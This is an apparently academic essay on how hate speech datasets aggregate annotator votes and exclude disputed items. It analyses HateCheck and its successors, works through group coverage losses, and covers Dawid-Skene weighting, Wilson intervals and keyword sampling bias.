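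Dataset makers who collect ratings on a scale must either average the ratings or count them as votes. *GPT-HateCheck* had three annotators rate each message from 1 (not hateful) to 5 and labelled it hateful if the average was above 3. Ratings of 5, 3 and 2 average 3.33, so the message would be labelled hateful, although only one annotator rated it above the midpoint and a majority vote would have made it non-hateful. Averaging gives more influence to annotators who use the ends of the scale, which is fair if they feel strongly about the message but unfair if they rate every message that way.

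### Letting some votes count for more

In MexHat, two annotators judged each clip, and any clip they disagreed on was labeled "hateful". Other dataset makers in the survey labeled ties "hateful", or assigned that label once the number of "hateful" votes passed a threshold. Makers who use these rules would rather label too much as hateful than miss some hate.

The downside can be large. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 posts are hateful, and that annotators each judge 95% of posts correctly and make mistakes independently of one another.

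| A post becomes "hateful" if | Hateful posts found, out of 100 | Other posts wrongly labelled, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two annotators says so | 100 | 88 |
| Both of two annotators say so | 90 | 2 |
| At least two of three annotators say so | 99 | 7 |

When one vote is enough to label a post hateful, almost half of the "hateful" labels are mistakes. Having a third annotator settle disagreements finds nearly as many hateful posts with a small fraction of the errors. The one-vote rule makes sense for selecting posts that someone will read again, but it produces poor training labels when hate is rare.

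Another option is to have an expert settle disagreements. *Hatemoji* did this for its training set of 5,912 posts with emoji, after two annotators had checked each entry. Röttger and colleagues report that crowdworkers and two experts labelled each of the Spanish tweets of 2019, and the majority across both groups decided the label. An expert is likely to apply the guidelines more consistently than a crowd, but an expert who decides alone does so on the hardest items, where any blind spot does the most damage and no one else reviews the decision.

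The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method in 1979 that weights annotators by their estimated accuracy, without requiring any items with known answers.

1. Give each item a starting probability of being hateful, equal to the share of "hateful" votes it received.
2. From these probabilities, estimate how common hateful items are, and how often each annotator votes "hateful" on hateful items and on non-hateful ones. An item with a probability of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a hateful item and 0.2 of a non-hateful one.
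3. Use each annotator's estimated error rates to recalculate every item's probability by Bayes' rule. A vote from someone who is seldom wrong moves the probability further.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle, and give each item its more probable label.

The method can overrule a majority. Suppose one annotator is right 95% of the time, two others are each right 60% of the time, and half of all items are hateful. If the accurate annotator votes "hateful" and the other two vote "non-hateful", the odds that the item is hateful are 19 × (2/3)² = 8.4 to 1, a probability of 89%. If only 10% of items are hateful, the same votes give a probability of 48%, so the label becomes "non-hateful".

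This works well when annotators differ in care but can do harm when they differ in knowledge, because the calculation assumes that each item has one correct label and that annotators make their mistakes independently. Suppose nine annotators don't know a dialect and the tenth does. If the nine misread the same greetings in the same way, the calculation treats their label as correct and marks down the tenth on the posts that only the tenth understood. The tenth's votes then lose weight on all other items too, which would not happen under a simple majority. The estimates are also unreliable for crowdworkers who label only a handful of items each.

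### How the rule decides which items pass

Suppose an item's gold label is "hateful" and 80% of potential annotators would agree. If three annotators chosen at random vote, the chance of three "hateful" votes is 0.8³ = 0.512, and the chance of exactly two is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The label is therefore confirmed by a majority of three 90% of the time. Under HateCheck's rule of four votes out of five, it is confirmed 74% of the time, and if all three annotators must agree, only 51%.

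The table extends this to other items. Each column is for a different share of possible annotators who would choose the gold label, and each entry is the chance of passing if annotators are drawn at random and vote independently.

| Votes required for the gold label | 95% would choose it | 80% | 50% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 90% | 64% | 25% | 4% |
| 2 of 3 | 99% | 90% | 50% | 10% |
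| 3 of 3 | 86% | 51% | 13% | 1% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.9% | 94% | 50% | 6% |
| 4 of 5 | 98% | 74% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 of 5 | 77% | 33% | 3% | 0% |

The last column shows how well each rule keeps out items with the wrong label, meaning those that four in five people would label differently. Four of five and unanimity of three do this equally well, since only about 1% of such items pass either rule. But four of five accepts far more of the items on which 80% of people agree with the gold label, because its two extra votes per item let it tolerate one dissenter. HateCheck's four-of-five rule is therefore a better choice than unanimity of three if the budget allows it.

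Each extra vote makes unanimity harder to reach, so dataset makers who add votes to improve their labels but still require unanimity will lose more of their clear items.

When most but not all people would give an item the same label, luck plays a large part in whether it counts as disputed. Out of 100 items on which 80% of people agree, a rule requiring four of five annotators to agree removes about 26, which differ from the other 74 only in which annotators happened to read them. A dataset with its disputed items removed therefore still contains many that other annotators might dispute. In a collected dataset with no predefined gold labels, a majority vote among three annotators always gives an item with 80% agreement a label, but about one time in ten it is the label most people would reject.

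### Finding out why an item is disputed

Dataset makers can first estimate how many cases would fail validation through careless slips alone. In HateCheck, each annotator departed from the usual label on about 1.5% of cases. If those votes had been spread at random, only eight or nine of the 3,901 cases would have received two or more of them and failed. In fact 22 cases failed, so slips explain at most about two fifths of the failures, and most of the failed cases probably were wrong or unclear in some way.

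To find the cause for a particular item, someone has to look at who dissented, at similar items and at the text itself.

| Cause | Typical signs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator error | The dissent comes from one or two people, who change their answer on a second look | Correct the votes or collect new ones |
| Unclear instructions | Many annotators split on the same kind of item, such as abuse of a profession | Rewrite the instructions and relabel every item of that kind |
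| Missing context | Annotators say that it depends on who is speaking, or what came before | Add the context, or state which reading to assume |
| Faulty text | Annotators find the item unnatural, or agree with each other on the "wrong" label | Rewrite and check it again, or drop it |
| Real difference of judgement | Careful annotators keep their answers and can give reasons | Keep the full votes, or drop the item and record it |

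Dataset makers can attribute a disputed item to the last cause, ambiguity, only after ruling out the other four, and few of them check all four.

Comparing the versions of a template can help show why an item failed validation. If all seven versions fail, the wording is probably the problem. If only one fails, the group's name may have changed what the sentence means. "[IDENTITY] can't become president" is a slight when the slot is filled with "women", but may be a correct statement about the law when it is filled with "immigrants". HateCheck dropped the whole template in either case to keep the dataset balanced.

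Annotators can help explain disagreements by reporting problems with a case as they vote. In *SEAHateCheck*, a suite of cases in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, they could label a case "nonsensical" and also flag unnatural phrasing or a meaning that depended on context. About 5% of the cases were nonsensical, which *SEAHateCheck* attributes to translation errors and cultural mismatches. If annotators could only choose "hateful" or "non-hateful", they would have had to guess at these cases, and their guesses would have looked like disagreement about hate.

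It also helps to separate cases without a majority from cases where the majority rejects the gold label, as *SGHateCheck* does. More votes may settle the first kind but will rarely help with the second, because most annotators already agree. In those cases, the dataset's creators have to check whether the sentence fails to express what they meant or the annotators misunderstood the instructions in the same way.

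### What the makers of test suites did with failed cases

HateCheck has several successors, and their makers dealt with failed cases in very different ways.

| Suite | Votes per case | Condition for staying | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | 5 | Four votes for the gold label | 22 of 3,901 failed and 173 removed |
| *Hatemoji* | 3 | No disagreement or flag, or approval on review | 289 of 3,930 reviewed and 119 replaced |
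| *MULTILINGUAL HATECHECK* | 3 | None | 2,465 of 36,582 marked and none removed |
| *SGHateCheck* | 3, or 2 in Tamil | A majority for the gold label | 532 of 10,926 removed |
| *SEAHateCheck* | 3 | All votes for the gold label and no flags | 2,836 of 16,415 removed |

*Hatemoji*, whose test suite covers hate expressed with emoji, has the most thorough procedure. Three annotators labelled every case and could flag unrealistic ones. The researchers reviewed the 289 cases that had a flag or any disagreement, and interviewed the annotators individually to find out whether the case or the annotator was at fault. They judged 119 of these cases to be ambiguous or unrealistic, wrote replacements, and sent those back for labelling. The annotators raised no further problems. The researchers left the other 170 cases unchanged, presumably because they attributed the flags and disagreements to annotator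 mistakes.

Replacing a case instead of removing it keeps the suite at its full size. However, the people who designed the cases also conducted the interviews, and an annotator may find it easier to admit a mistake than to tell the researchers that their sentence is bad. The procedure would also be hard to repeat on a larger scale. Röttger and colleagues had more than 120 annotators in ten languages, hired through a crowdwork company, and knew almost nothing about them.

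The team removed no cases, although a majority of annotators had rejected the gold label on 6.7% of them. It accepted its language experts' view that the annotators had mostly misapplied the guidelines. It published every vote and marked the affected cases and templates so that users can do their own filtering.

Occasional slips can hardly explain why majorities of annotators rejected 21% of the gold labels in French, against 0.7% in Italian. If mistakes had been spread evenly over the cases, each French annotator would have had to depart from the gold label about 30% of the time to produce this result, compared with 5% in Italian and 50% for guessing. Crowdworkers can be that careless, and a lower error rate would have been enough if the mistakes were concentrated in a few kinds of case, such as abuse of unprotected groups. Either way, the sensible next step was to have new annotators label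 the 789 disputed French cases again. If they had agreed with the experts, the fault lay with the first annotators, and otherwise with the sentences or the guidelines. Keeping the cases without this check means that anyone who tests a model in French uses gold labels that most annotators rejected in about one case out of five.

*SGHateCheck* removed every case without a majority for the gold label. Of the 532 cases removed, 375 were in Tamil. This was 13% of the Tamil cases, compared with 1.4% in Singlish, 2.0% in Malay and 2.5% in Mandarin. Tamil was the only language with two votes per case. The two annotators disagreed on 292 of the removed Tamil cases, and on the other 83 they agreed on a label that differed from the gold label.

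The Tamil cases were probably no harder than the rest. In Mandarin, the three annotators split two to one on 511 cases and chose three different labels on seven. If only two had voted, they would have disagreed on about two thirds of the 511 and all of the seven, or about 348 cases (12%). The Tamil annotators disagreed on 10%. Mandarin lost few cases because a third vote settled almost every split.

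A third Tamil vote would also have been cheap. In the other three languages, annotators disagreed on 1,009 cases, and 994 of these had a two-to-one majority. At least 85% of those majorities matched the gold label. At the same rates, 292 additional votes would have kept around 250 Tamil cases. Most of the loss therefore stems from the budget and has little to do with Tamil speakers or Tamil hate speech, but a reader who saw only the number of exclusions per language could easily conclude otherwise.

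*SEAHateCheck* builds on that earlier work with a stricter rule. It kept a case only if all three annotators chose the template's label and nobody flagged a problem, which left 13,579 of 16,415 cases (83%). The unanimity requirement alone is enough to explain much of the loss. In Singlish, Malay and Mandarin, 157 of 8,075 cases (1.9%) failed *SGHateCheck*'s majority rule, but at least 1,009 (12.5%) would have failed a unanimity rule applied to the same votes.

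The makers call the surviving cases "high-quality", which is fair, but the excluded cases were not necessarily bad. If each annotator mislabels 3% of clear cases, about one clear case in eleven will fail a rule that requires three unanimous votes. Losing some good cases is acceptable in a suite meant to test basic abilities, provided the losses don't fall mainly on one group or one kind of speech. Having a fourth person quickly review every two-to-one case would have recovered many of them.

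These teams' rules are all defensible, but their counts of removed cases are hardly comparable. The counts depend on the number of votes, the rule and whether anyone tried to repair the text, as well as on how clear the cases were. Repair is the best option while a test suite is still being built and is small enough for someone to read every failed case. Makers who can't repair failed cases should at least mark them and publish the votes, because users can delete a marked case but can't restore a missing one.

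### Cases written by language models

Some dataset makers ask a language model to write test cases, since templates tend to produce short, stiff sentences. A model can write thousands of cases in the time people need to check a few hundred, so people usually check only a sample.

*GPT-HateCheck* used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, to write 5,874 messages about HateCheck's seven target groups or about no group. Each prompt described the ability to be tested, such as recognising a threat. A second model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then filtered the messages by checking them against statements the researchers had written. For messages that reject hate with a negation, for example, the statement "That text contains a negation" had to be true. The program then deleted the negating words and checked whether the remainder was hate speech. Filtering left 4,731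 messages.

Annotators judged 951 of the original messages: all 795 about trans people and all 156 without a target group. Their label matched the intended one for 91.48% of these messages and for 92.65% of those that passed the filter. The filter therefore barely improved the labels, although it discarded about a fifth of the messages. These percentages imply that annotators agreed with the intended label on nearly nine in ten of the discarded messages. A doctoral student who judged whether each message suited its test approved about two thirds of them.

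The filter did somewhat better on suitability. The same student judged that 83.28% of messages fitted their test before filtering and 88.57% did afterwards. But a person who had read the 951 messages could have removed the unsuitable ones directly and kept the good ones, so there was little reason to rely on the model for those messages.

Nobody labelled the nearly 4,000 messages about the other six groups (women, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants). Only the filter classified them, so the 92.65% is evidence about only one group and a few untargeted tests. The researchers could have spread the same 951 judgements over all eight categories. About 120 messages in each would have given a rough estimate for every group and shown whether one was much worse than the others.

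One published example in HateCheck's test for reclaimed slurs expresses pride in being trans but contains no slur. Its label is correct, but the message doesn't test reclaimed slurs. Another, in the test for abuse of unprotected groups, calls for the eradication of all heterosexuals. It is labelled "non-hateful", though sexual orientation is a protected characteristic under HateCheck's definition. An annotator who voted "hateful" would be right, but the vote would count as a disagreement with the gold label.

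*SEAHateCheck* used a language model to write 19,802 new cases in a more colloquial style, with validated template cases as examples. It calls the new cases "silver" and the validated template cases "gold". Native speakers checked 100 silver cases in each of four languages, and 72% passed overall, from 61% in Tagalog to 80% in Vietnamese. If the samples are typical, around 5,500 of all the silver cases would fail.

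Even that estimate may be too favourable. To pass, a case was supposed to have a unanimous label and match both the target group and the test it was written for. Yet in Indonesian, 72% of the cases passed, while the average score for matching the test was only 0.47 out of 1. Both figures can't be right if a pass required a match, so the pass rate probably counts only agreement on the label. The score for matching the test was no higher than 0.70 in any of the four languages, which means a substantial share of silver cases don't test the ability they are filed under.

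The annotators are unlikely to have caused the low scores, because they reliably distinguished 15 control cases that belonged to the stated test from 15 that belonged to a different one. *GPT-HateCheck* had no such control, so the suspicion that its crowdworkers read carelessly remains untested.

Checking a sample gives an estimate of how many cases are bad, but it doesn't identify the bad cases outside the sample. The 19,402 unchecked silver cases keep the label that the prompt asked for, and users have no votes to filter them by. The makers reported models' results on silver and gold cases separately, so readers can at least set the silver results aside.

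## How excluding items changes which groups are covered

When annotators dispute posts about one group more often than posts about others, removing disputed items shrinks that group's share of the dataset. HateCheck tried to prevent this and reports enough figures to show what was lost by doing so.

### Writing and checking HateCheck's cases

Röttger and colleagues listed 59 abilities that a hate speech model might need, such as recognising a threat. They compiled the list from earlier research and from interviews with 21 staff members of 16 British, German and American organisations, most of which monitor and report online hate. They chose 29 of these abilities and wrote a test for each. Eighteen tests consist of hateful cases, and the other 11 consist of non-hateful cases that resemble hateful ones, such as posts that quote hate speech to condemn it.

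A template with a slot for a group's name produces seven cases, one each for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. A template with a slot for a slur produces 18, because the suite uses two or three slurs for each group. The 460 templates and 406 individually written sentences gave 3,901 cases in total.

Ten annotators, all with experience of at least one other hate speech dataset, checked the labels over two weeks. In the first week they learned the task, labelled 100 practice cases and received individual feedback. *Improving the Evaluation and Effectiveness of Hate Speech Detection Models* (Röttger, 2023) describes this training as prescriptive, so the annotators applied the suite's definition of hate speech instead of their own. In the second week each labelled about 2,000 cases, which gave every case five votes. Seven of the ten identified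 as white, two as Middle Eastern and one as having a mixed ethnic background. None was over 39, and eight had experienced online abuse.

At least four of the five annotators chose the gold label on 3,879 cases (99.4%). Röttger and colleagues removed the other 22 cases and 151 more that came from the same templates, which left 3,728.

### Why one failure took out a whole template

Suppose a suite has ten templates, each with a version for seven groups, and annotators reject the gold label on a single case, the version of one template about immigrants. If the makers delete only that case, immigrants have nine cases and every other group has ten. A model that gets all versions of this template wrong and everything else right then scores 100% on immigrants and 90% on the other six groups, although it treats all seven alike. If the makers delete the whole template, the model scores 100% on every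 group. The comparison between groups is fair again, but the suite no longer includes a template that the model fails on.

In HateCheck, each group kept 421 cases from templates with a slot for the group's name, but the total number of cases about each group in the finished suite ranges from 463 (trans people and immigrants) to 551 (gay people), according to *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (Jin, Wanner and Koya, 2024). The totals differ because some groups have more slurs in the suite than others, and only some have cases with reclaimed slurs or with harmless words that look like slurs.

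### What the exclusions removed

The exclusions removed 96 of 2,659 hateful cases (3.6%) and 77 of 1,242 non-hateful ones (6.2%). The paper gives the size of each test only after the exclusions, but the original sizes can be inferred by assuming that each template-based test began with 20 templates, except the test of hateful slurs, which began with 10, and the test of positive statements, which began with 30. These numbers add up to the published total of 460 templates. Subtracting the final test sizes from the inferred ones gives losses of exactly 96 hateful and 77 non-hateful cases, so the assumption is almost certainly right.

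| Test | Gold label | Cases written | Cases removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate expressed with a slur | Hateful | 180 | 36 | 20% |
| Hate with spaces between words left out | Hateful | 173 | 32 | 18% |
| Condemning hate by referring to it | Non-hateful | 173 | 32 | 18% |
| Positive statements about a group | Non-hateful | 210 | 21 | 10% |
| Neutral statements about a group | Non-hateful | 140 | 14 | 10% |
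| Hateful statements reversed by a negation | Non-hateful | 140 | 7 | 5% |
| Direct threats | Hateful | 140 | 7 | 5% |
| Hate continued in a second sentence | Hateful | 140 | 7 | 5% |
| Hate phrased as an opinion | Hateful | 140 | 7 | 5% |
| Hate with two letters swapped | Hateful | 140 | 7 | 5% |
| Abuse of unprotected groups | Non-hateful | 65 | 3 | 5% |
| The other 18 tests | Both | 2,260 | 0 | 0% |

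By the same reconstruction, each group lost 22 to 26 cases, or 4.4% to 5.1% of the cases about it. The exclusions therefore barely changed the balance between groups, as Röttger and colleagues intended. The balance between kinds of speech changed more, since the test of hateful slurs lost a fifth of its cases and most tests lost none.

The slur test lost so many cases because one failed case removes its whole template, and a slur template has 18 cases, compared with seven for a template that names a group. The extra cases also give each slur template more chances to fail. The makers dropped four of the 25 slur templates and 14 of the 435 that name a group. Slur cases also failed about twice as often individually (roughly 1% against 0.5%), though this rests on four or five failures. Some annotators may not have known a word, since six of the ten were British and the list includes a slur for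 Mexican immigrants to the United States.

Nine of the 110 non-hateful templates failed validation, compared with nine of the 350 hateful ones. The non-hateful templates include praise of a group and condemnations of hate, which test whether a model wrongly flags harmless speech. Annotators probably found them harder to label because many repeat hostile words for a harmless purpose.

Röttger and colleagues deleted 151 sound cases along with the 22 failures to avoid a gap of at most 3.4% between groups. At most 15 of the failures named a group. If the researchers had deleted only the failures, and all 15 had concerned the same group, that group would have had 420 cases and the others 435. They could have kept the sound cases and told users to compare groups only on complete templates.

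Users can still do this, because Röttger and colleagues released the votes on all 3,901 cases. They also need to read the paper, because the description of the released files gives low agreement as the reason for all 173 exclusions, when it was the reason for only 22.

Replacing the failed cases, as Hatemoji did, would also have taken little extra work. Five votes on each of 173 new cases come to 865 votes, or about 87 per annotator, and each annotator had just labelled 2,000 cases in a week.

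### When the same words mean different things

The makers removed 18 templates and three individually written sentences, each of which must have contained at least one of the 22 failures. So 17 templates failed in exactly one version and one failed in two. At least four annotators had confirmed the label in every other version, so the templates' wording alone was rarely the problem.

Careless slips could explain eight or nine of the 22 failures, by the estimate in the previous section. Many of the others probably occurred because the name or slur in the slot changed what the sentence meant. For example, "[IDENTITY] can't become president" would be a slight about women but possibly a correct statement about immigrants. HateCheck gives all versions of a template the same gold label, so one of these two would have the wrong label, and careful annotators would reject it.

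Deleting a template whose correct label depends on the group keeps the suite consistent, but it also removes a test that a model would fail if it ignored the group and reacted only to the surrounding words. A suite in which the label never changes with the group cannot detect that failure.

*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* raises the related question of whether people tolerate a derogatory remark about a political group but call the same remark about a racial group hate speech, and suggests using HateCheck's templates to find out. The 18 deleted templates would be a natural place to start, although they are too few to give a firm answer.

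There is a good argument for deleting a template from the main suite if annotators read it differently for different groups. Jin and colleagues took 333 templates that name a group, each with a version for seven groups, and measured how far a model's hatefulness score for each version departed from the median of the seven. On average, all five detection models scored the versions about gay people, Black people and Muslims above the median, and those about women and disabled people below it. Jin and colleagues treat these differences as bias, which is fair only if the seven versions are equally hateful. Removing the templates that annotators read differently makes this more plausible.

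A yes-or-no vote doesn't measure how hateful an item is. One of HateCheck's templates is "[IDENTITY] belong in a zoo". Five annotators can agree that every version is hateful, but the version about Black people echoes a long tradition of racist comparisons with animals, and a reader could reasonably find it worse than the version about women. A higher score for the version about Black people is therefore not necessarily an error.

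The best treatment depends on how annotators voted. If they agree on one label for women and another for immigrants, the template isn't ambiguous, and the dataset's makers can give each version its own label and put it in a separate test. If annotators split on one version, a flag such as the one in *MULTILINGUAL HATECHECK* lets users leave the template out of group comparisons while keeping it in the dataset. Deletion suits badly written sentences, which seem to have been few.

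### Kinds of speech that never became cases

Röttger and colleagues dropped 30 of their 59 candidate abilities before any annotator saw a case. Some required images or the rest of a conversation, but HateCheck covers only single English texts. Others, such as recognising hateful jokes, had no clear right answer. An audit that starts from the annotators' votes will miss this cut, which removed about half of the list. The 173 cases excluded later were 4.4% of the total.

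Templates limit coverage too. Each sentence has to make sense for all seven groups, which rules out hostility specific to one group, such as stereotypes about women. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that later suites add such cases. The messages in *GPT-HateCheck*, which a language model wrote without templates, differ by group. When Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 label the emotions in them, anger and fear dominated the hateful messages about Muslims and immigrants, and disgust dominated those about Black and disabled people. Because one model labelled another model's writing, these results are weak evidence about real posts, but they show the kind of variety that shared templates leave out.

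Each slot also takes only one group at a time, so HateCheck has no cases of the "racialised and gendered" abuse that a Black woman described in an interview with Röttger and colleagues. It doesn't cover age, pregnancy or familial status either, although its definition of hate speech includes all three as protected characteristics. Its equal representation applies only to the seven groups it covers.

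### Removing disputed posts from a collected dataset

Researchers who collect real posts have no templates, so they can't restore balance by deleting the matching cases. Suppose they have 1,000 hateful posts about group A and 200 about group B, and annotators dispute 10% of the first set and 40% of the second. Excluding the disputed posts leaves 900 about group A and 120 about group B, which lowers group B's share from about 17% to about 12%.

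| | Group A | Group B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts collected | 1,000 | 200 | 16.7% |
| Disputed and removed | 100 | 80 | 44.4% |
| Kept | 900 | 120 | 11.8% |

Group B accounted for a sixth of the posts but nearly half of the exclusions. If annotators had disagreed on the same percentage of posts for both groups, B's share of the remaining posts would have stayed at 16.7%.

Excluding items can also change which kinds of speech about a group are covered, even if the group keeps its share of the dataset. Suppose that 100 of the posts about B are open insults, of which annotators dispute 10, and another 100 are insinuations, of which they dispute 70. Excluding the disputed posts leaves 90 insults and 30 insinuations, so insinuations fall from half of the posts about B to a quarter. Adding more posts about B would restore its 16.7% share, but if the new posts were mostly insults,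 a model trained on them would learn little about how people usually insinuate things about B.

Annotators who belong to group B may cause the disputes. Suppose they recognise an insinuation that the others miss, and the dataset keeps only posts on which at least four of five annotators agree. If one of the five belongs to B, the other four outvote that person and the post stays in the dataset as "non-hateful". If two belong to B, the vote splits three to two and the post is excluded. Either way, the dataset doesn't contain the post as an example of hate.

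Fleisig and colleagues treat disagreement between the targeted group and the majority as a sign that the majority label may be wrong. Their model predicts which group a post targets and how members of that group would rate it. This approach can help choose which disputed posts members of the group should re-review before anyone deletes them.

### Whether annotators disagree more about some groups

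Nobody appears to have published the most useful evidence, which would be the percentage of posts about each target group that an agreement rule removes from a collected dataset. Several studies measure something close to it, and their results suggest that the percentages would differ between groups.

*Targeted Identity Group Prediction in Hate Speech Corpora* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) uses the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 annotators labeled 50,070 comments from Reddit, YouTube and Twitter. Annotators marked which kinds of group, if any, each comment was about. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, varied widely by kind of group.

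| Kind of group | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Religion | 0.80 |
| Disability | 0.74 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.72 |
| Gender | 0.71 |
| Race | 0.67 |
| National origin | 0.57 |
| Age | 0.34 |

Age was the rarest of these categories, and rare labels lower both alpha and kappa. But disability was the next rarest and had the second-highest alpha, so rarity isn't the whole explanation. Comments about national origin often concerned race as well, which may have made it hard for annotators to choose between the two.

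These values measure agreement on whom a comment is about, and annotators who agree on that may still disagree on whether it is hateful. The values still matter for coverage because counting exclusions by group requires knowing which group each comment is about, and annotators often disagreed on this for age and national origin.

Sachdeva and colleagues removed annotators who failed quality checks, which cut the corpus from 50,070 comments to 39,565, a loss of 21%. One check was whether annotators identified the targets of comments satisfactorily. If comments about some groups have less obvious targets, the corpus may have lost a larger share of those comments.

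Low disagreement on posts about a group doesn't always mean the labels are valid. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) notes that older adults can hold different views on ageing from crowdworkers, most of whom are younger. Young annotators might agree that a joke about dementia is harmless, and that label would pass any agreement rule even if many older readers would reject it. An audit of exclusions can't detect this, because the people who would have disagreed weren't among the annotators.

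There is more direct evidence on how exclusion changes the mix of labels. Muhumuza and colleagues found that annotators disagreed on 67.9% of HateXplain's offensive posts and 35.5% of its normal ones. Keeping only unanimous posts would therefore have left about 32% of the offensive posts and 65% of the normal ones, doubling the ratio of normal to offensive posts. In fact, HateXplain dropped only posts on which all three annotators chose different labels.

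The effect on hateful posts can be even larger. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* reports a dataset of tweets with three votes each, in which pairs of annotators agreed 72% of the time, Fleiss' kappa was 0.16 and 14% of tweets were hateful. If the majority vote decided each label, these three figures determine how the votes split.

1. With three votes, a split item has one agreeing pair out of three. If *u* is the share of unanimous tweets, *u* + (1 − *u*)/3 = 0.72, so *u* is 0.58.
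2. Observed agreement of 0.72 and a kappa of 0.16 imply an expected agreement of 0.667, which means that about 21% of all votes were "hateful".
3. To produce these totals with 14% of tweets labelled hateful, about 3.6% of tweets must have three "hateful" votes and 10.5% must have two.

A unanimity rule would therefore remove about three quarters of the hateful tweets and a little over a third of the others. The published figures are rounded, so the share of hateful tweets lost could be between about 70% and 80%. Some of the split votes will have come from careless workers, and losing those tweets would matter little. But because the rule would remove hateful tweets at twice the rate of others, it would change the dataset far more than one would expect from the overall removal rate of 42%.

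Evidence on dialect is only starting to appear. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes MuDAS, a collection of Arabic posts for detecting sexism in which three native speakers of each dialect labelled the posts in that dialect. The annotators are therefore unlikely to disagree because they don't know the dialect. But because only three people labelled each dialect, a higher rate of disputed posts in one dialect could reflect one careless or unusually strict annotator rather than the dialect itself.

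Annotators from the relevant community may still disagree about reclaimed slurs. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* found low agreement on real posts, and it criticises studies that compare group members with outsiders for treating all members as if they judged alike. A strict agreement rule would probably remove most of these posts. In HateCheck, by contrast, all 81 cases of reclaimed slurs were kept. Röttger and colleagues had written those cases to be clear, and before the main annotation they asked people they knew from the relevant groups whether the cases were valid and realistic. Everyone they asked agreed that they were.

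### Auditing the exclusions

Dataset makers can measure these losses themselves with a spreadsheet, provided that they keep the votes on everything they remove.

1. Before removing anything, record each item's target group, its label by majority vote (or its gold label in a test suite) and its kind of speech, such as open insult, insinuation, reclaimed slur or counter-speech. For collected posts, also record the dialect if annotators can identify it.
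2. If annotators disagree on the target group, divide the item between the groups. A post that three of five annotators place under race and two under national origin counts as 0.6 and 0.4 of a post. Sachdeva and colleagues used shares of this kind as training labels.
3. For each group, label and kind of speech, divide the number of items removed by the number that annotators labelled. In a test suite, count failed items separately from those removed only to keep the balance.
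4. Calculate the same rate for combinations, such as insinuations about group B, wherever there are enough items.
5. Give each rate a confidence interval, and look closely at groups whose intervals lie well apart.
6. Read a sample of the removed items from each of these groups and work out why annotators disagreed.
7. Refill the gap, reweight the remaining items or report the loss.

The Wilson interval suits step 5 because it gives sensible results even with few items. If *p* is the share removed out of *n* items and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, its ends are [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*). The interval is 8% to 12% for group A, with 100 of 1,000 posts removed, and 33% to 47% for group B, with 80 of 200 removed, so the removal rates clearly differ. If B had only ten posts and lost four, the interval would be 17% to 69%, and the makers could conclude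 very little about B's removal rate.

Confidence intervals for exclusion rates in a test suite should count templates rather than cases. HateCheck removed two of the ten templates in its test of hateful slurs, and with them 36 of its 180 cases. The interval for two out of ten is 6% to 51%, while the interval for 36 out of 180 is only 15% to 26%. The test did lose a fifth of its cases, but another set of slur templates might have lost far fewer or far more.

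Refilling means collecting and labelling new posts about the groups that lost posts. To replace the 80 excluded posts about group B, the makers would need about 133 new ones, because annotators would probably dispute 40% of those as well. Refilling restores the number of posts about B but not the difficult ones, since the new posts have to pass the same rule. The resulting 200 posts may all be easier than the typical post about B.

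Reweighting restores each category's original share of the dataset at no extra cost. For each category, the dataset's makers divide the number of items before exclusion by the number kept, and count each remaining item that many times. In the example, posts about A and open insults about B get a weight of 1.11, and insinuations about B get 3.33. However, 30 insinuations now stand in for 100, so a wrong label among them has three times the effect. The method also assumes that the 30 on which annotators agreed resemble the 70 on which they didn't, which is doubtful.

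Dataset makers should routinely report how many items each group lost, whichever remedy they choose. A table of each group's item counts before and after exclusion takes up little space, and readers can't reconstruct it from a single total. For HateCheck, reconstructing the losses for each test worked only because the original numbers of templates were round. If the disputed items are well written and annotators read them differently, the makers should prefer keeping them in a separate file to refilling or reweighting, which both replace difficult material with easier material.

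### What keyword sampling leaves out

Less than 3% of posts on Twitter are hateful, according to *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, so a random sample of 10,000 tweets would contain fewer than 300 hateful ones. To save money, many dataset makers collect only posts that contain words from a list of slurs and insults. This excludes hateful posts without a listed word before annotation begins.

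The researchers compared datasets by their relative coverage, which is the number of hateful posts without a listed word as a percentage of the number with one. It was 0% for four datasets that relied on keywords and 10.4% for one that combined keywords with random sampling. For their own dataset, they trained five kinds of model on five older datasets, ran them on a large random sample of tweets, and had people label a selection of the tweets that at least one model rated as likely to be hateful. The resulting dataset had a relative coverage of 14.6%, so about one in eight of its hateful tweets contained no listed word. The true proportion on Twitter is probably higher, since the models were trained largely on datasets built with keywords.

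Keyword lists can also favour some groups over others. When Röttger and colleagues chose slurs for HateCheck, they took the most frequently reported ones from Hatebase, a crowdsourced list that other researchers have used to collect tweets. Hatebase had no category for immigration status, so they chose two slurs against immigrants on their own. A keyword list built from Hatebase's categories could therefore leave out immigrants. Groups attacked mostly through insinuation may also hardly appear in datasets built from keywords.

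Other sampling choices can narrow a dataset further. In one widely used collection of 16,914 tweets, a single user wrote 96% of the racist tweets and another wrote 44% of the sexist ones. Even if annotators agreed on every tweet, the racist tweets would still mostly show how one person expresses racism.

HateCheck lost 4.4% of its cases after annotation and HateXplain lost 4.6% of its posts. Where exclusion rules are this mild, keyword sampling probably harms coverage more than excluding disputed items does. Under a unanimity rule, exclusion can do more harm, as the estimated loss of three quarters of the hateful tweets shows. The two losses also add up, since dataset makers who pay to find hateful posts without obvious keywords may then delete many of them over annotator disagreement.

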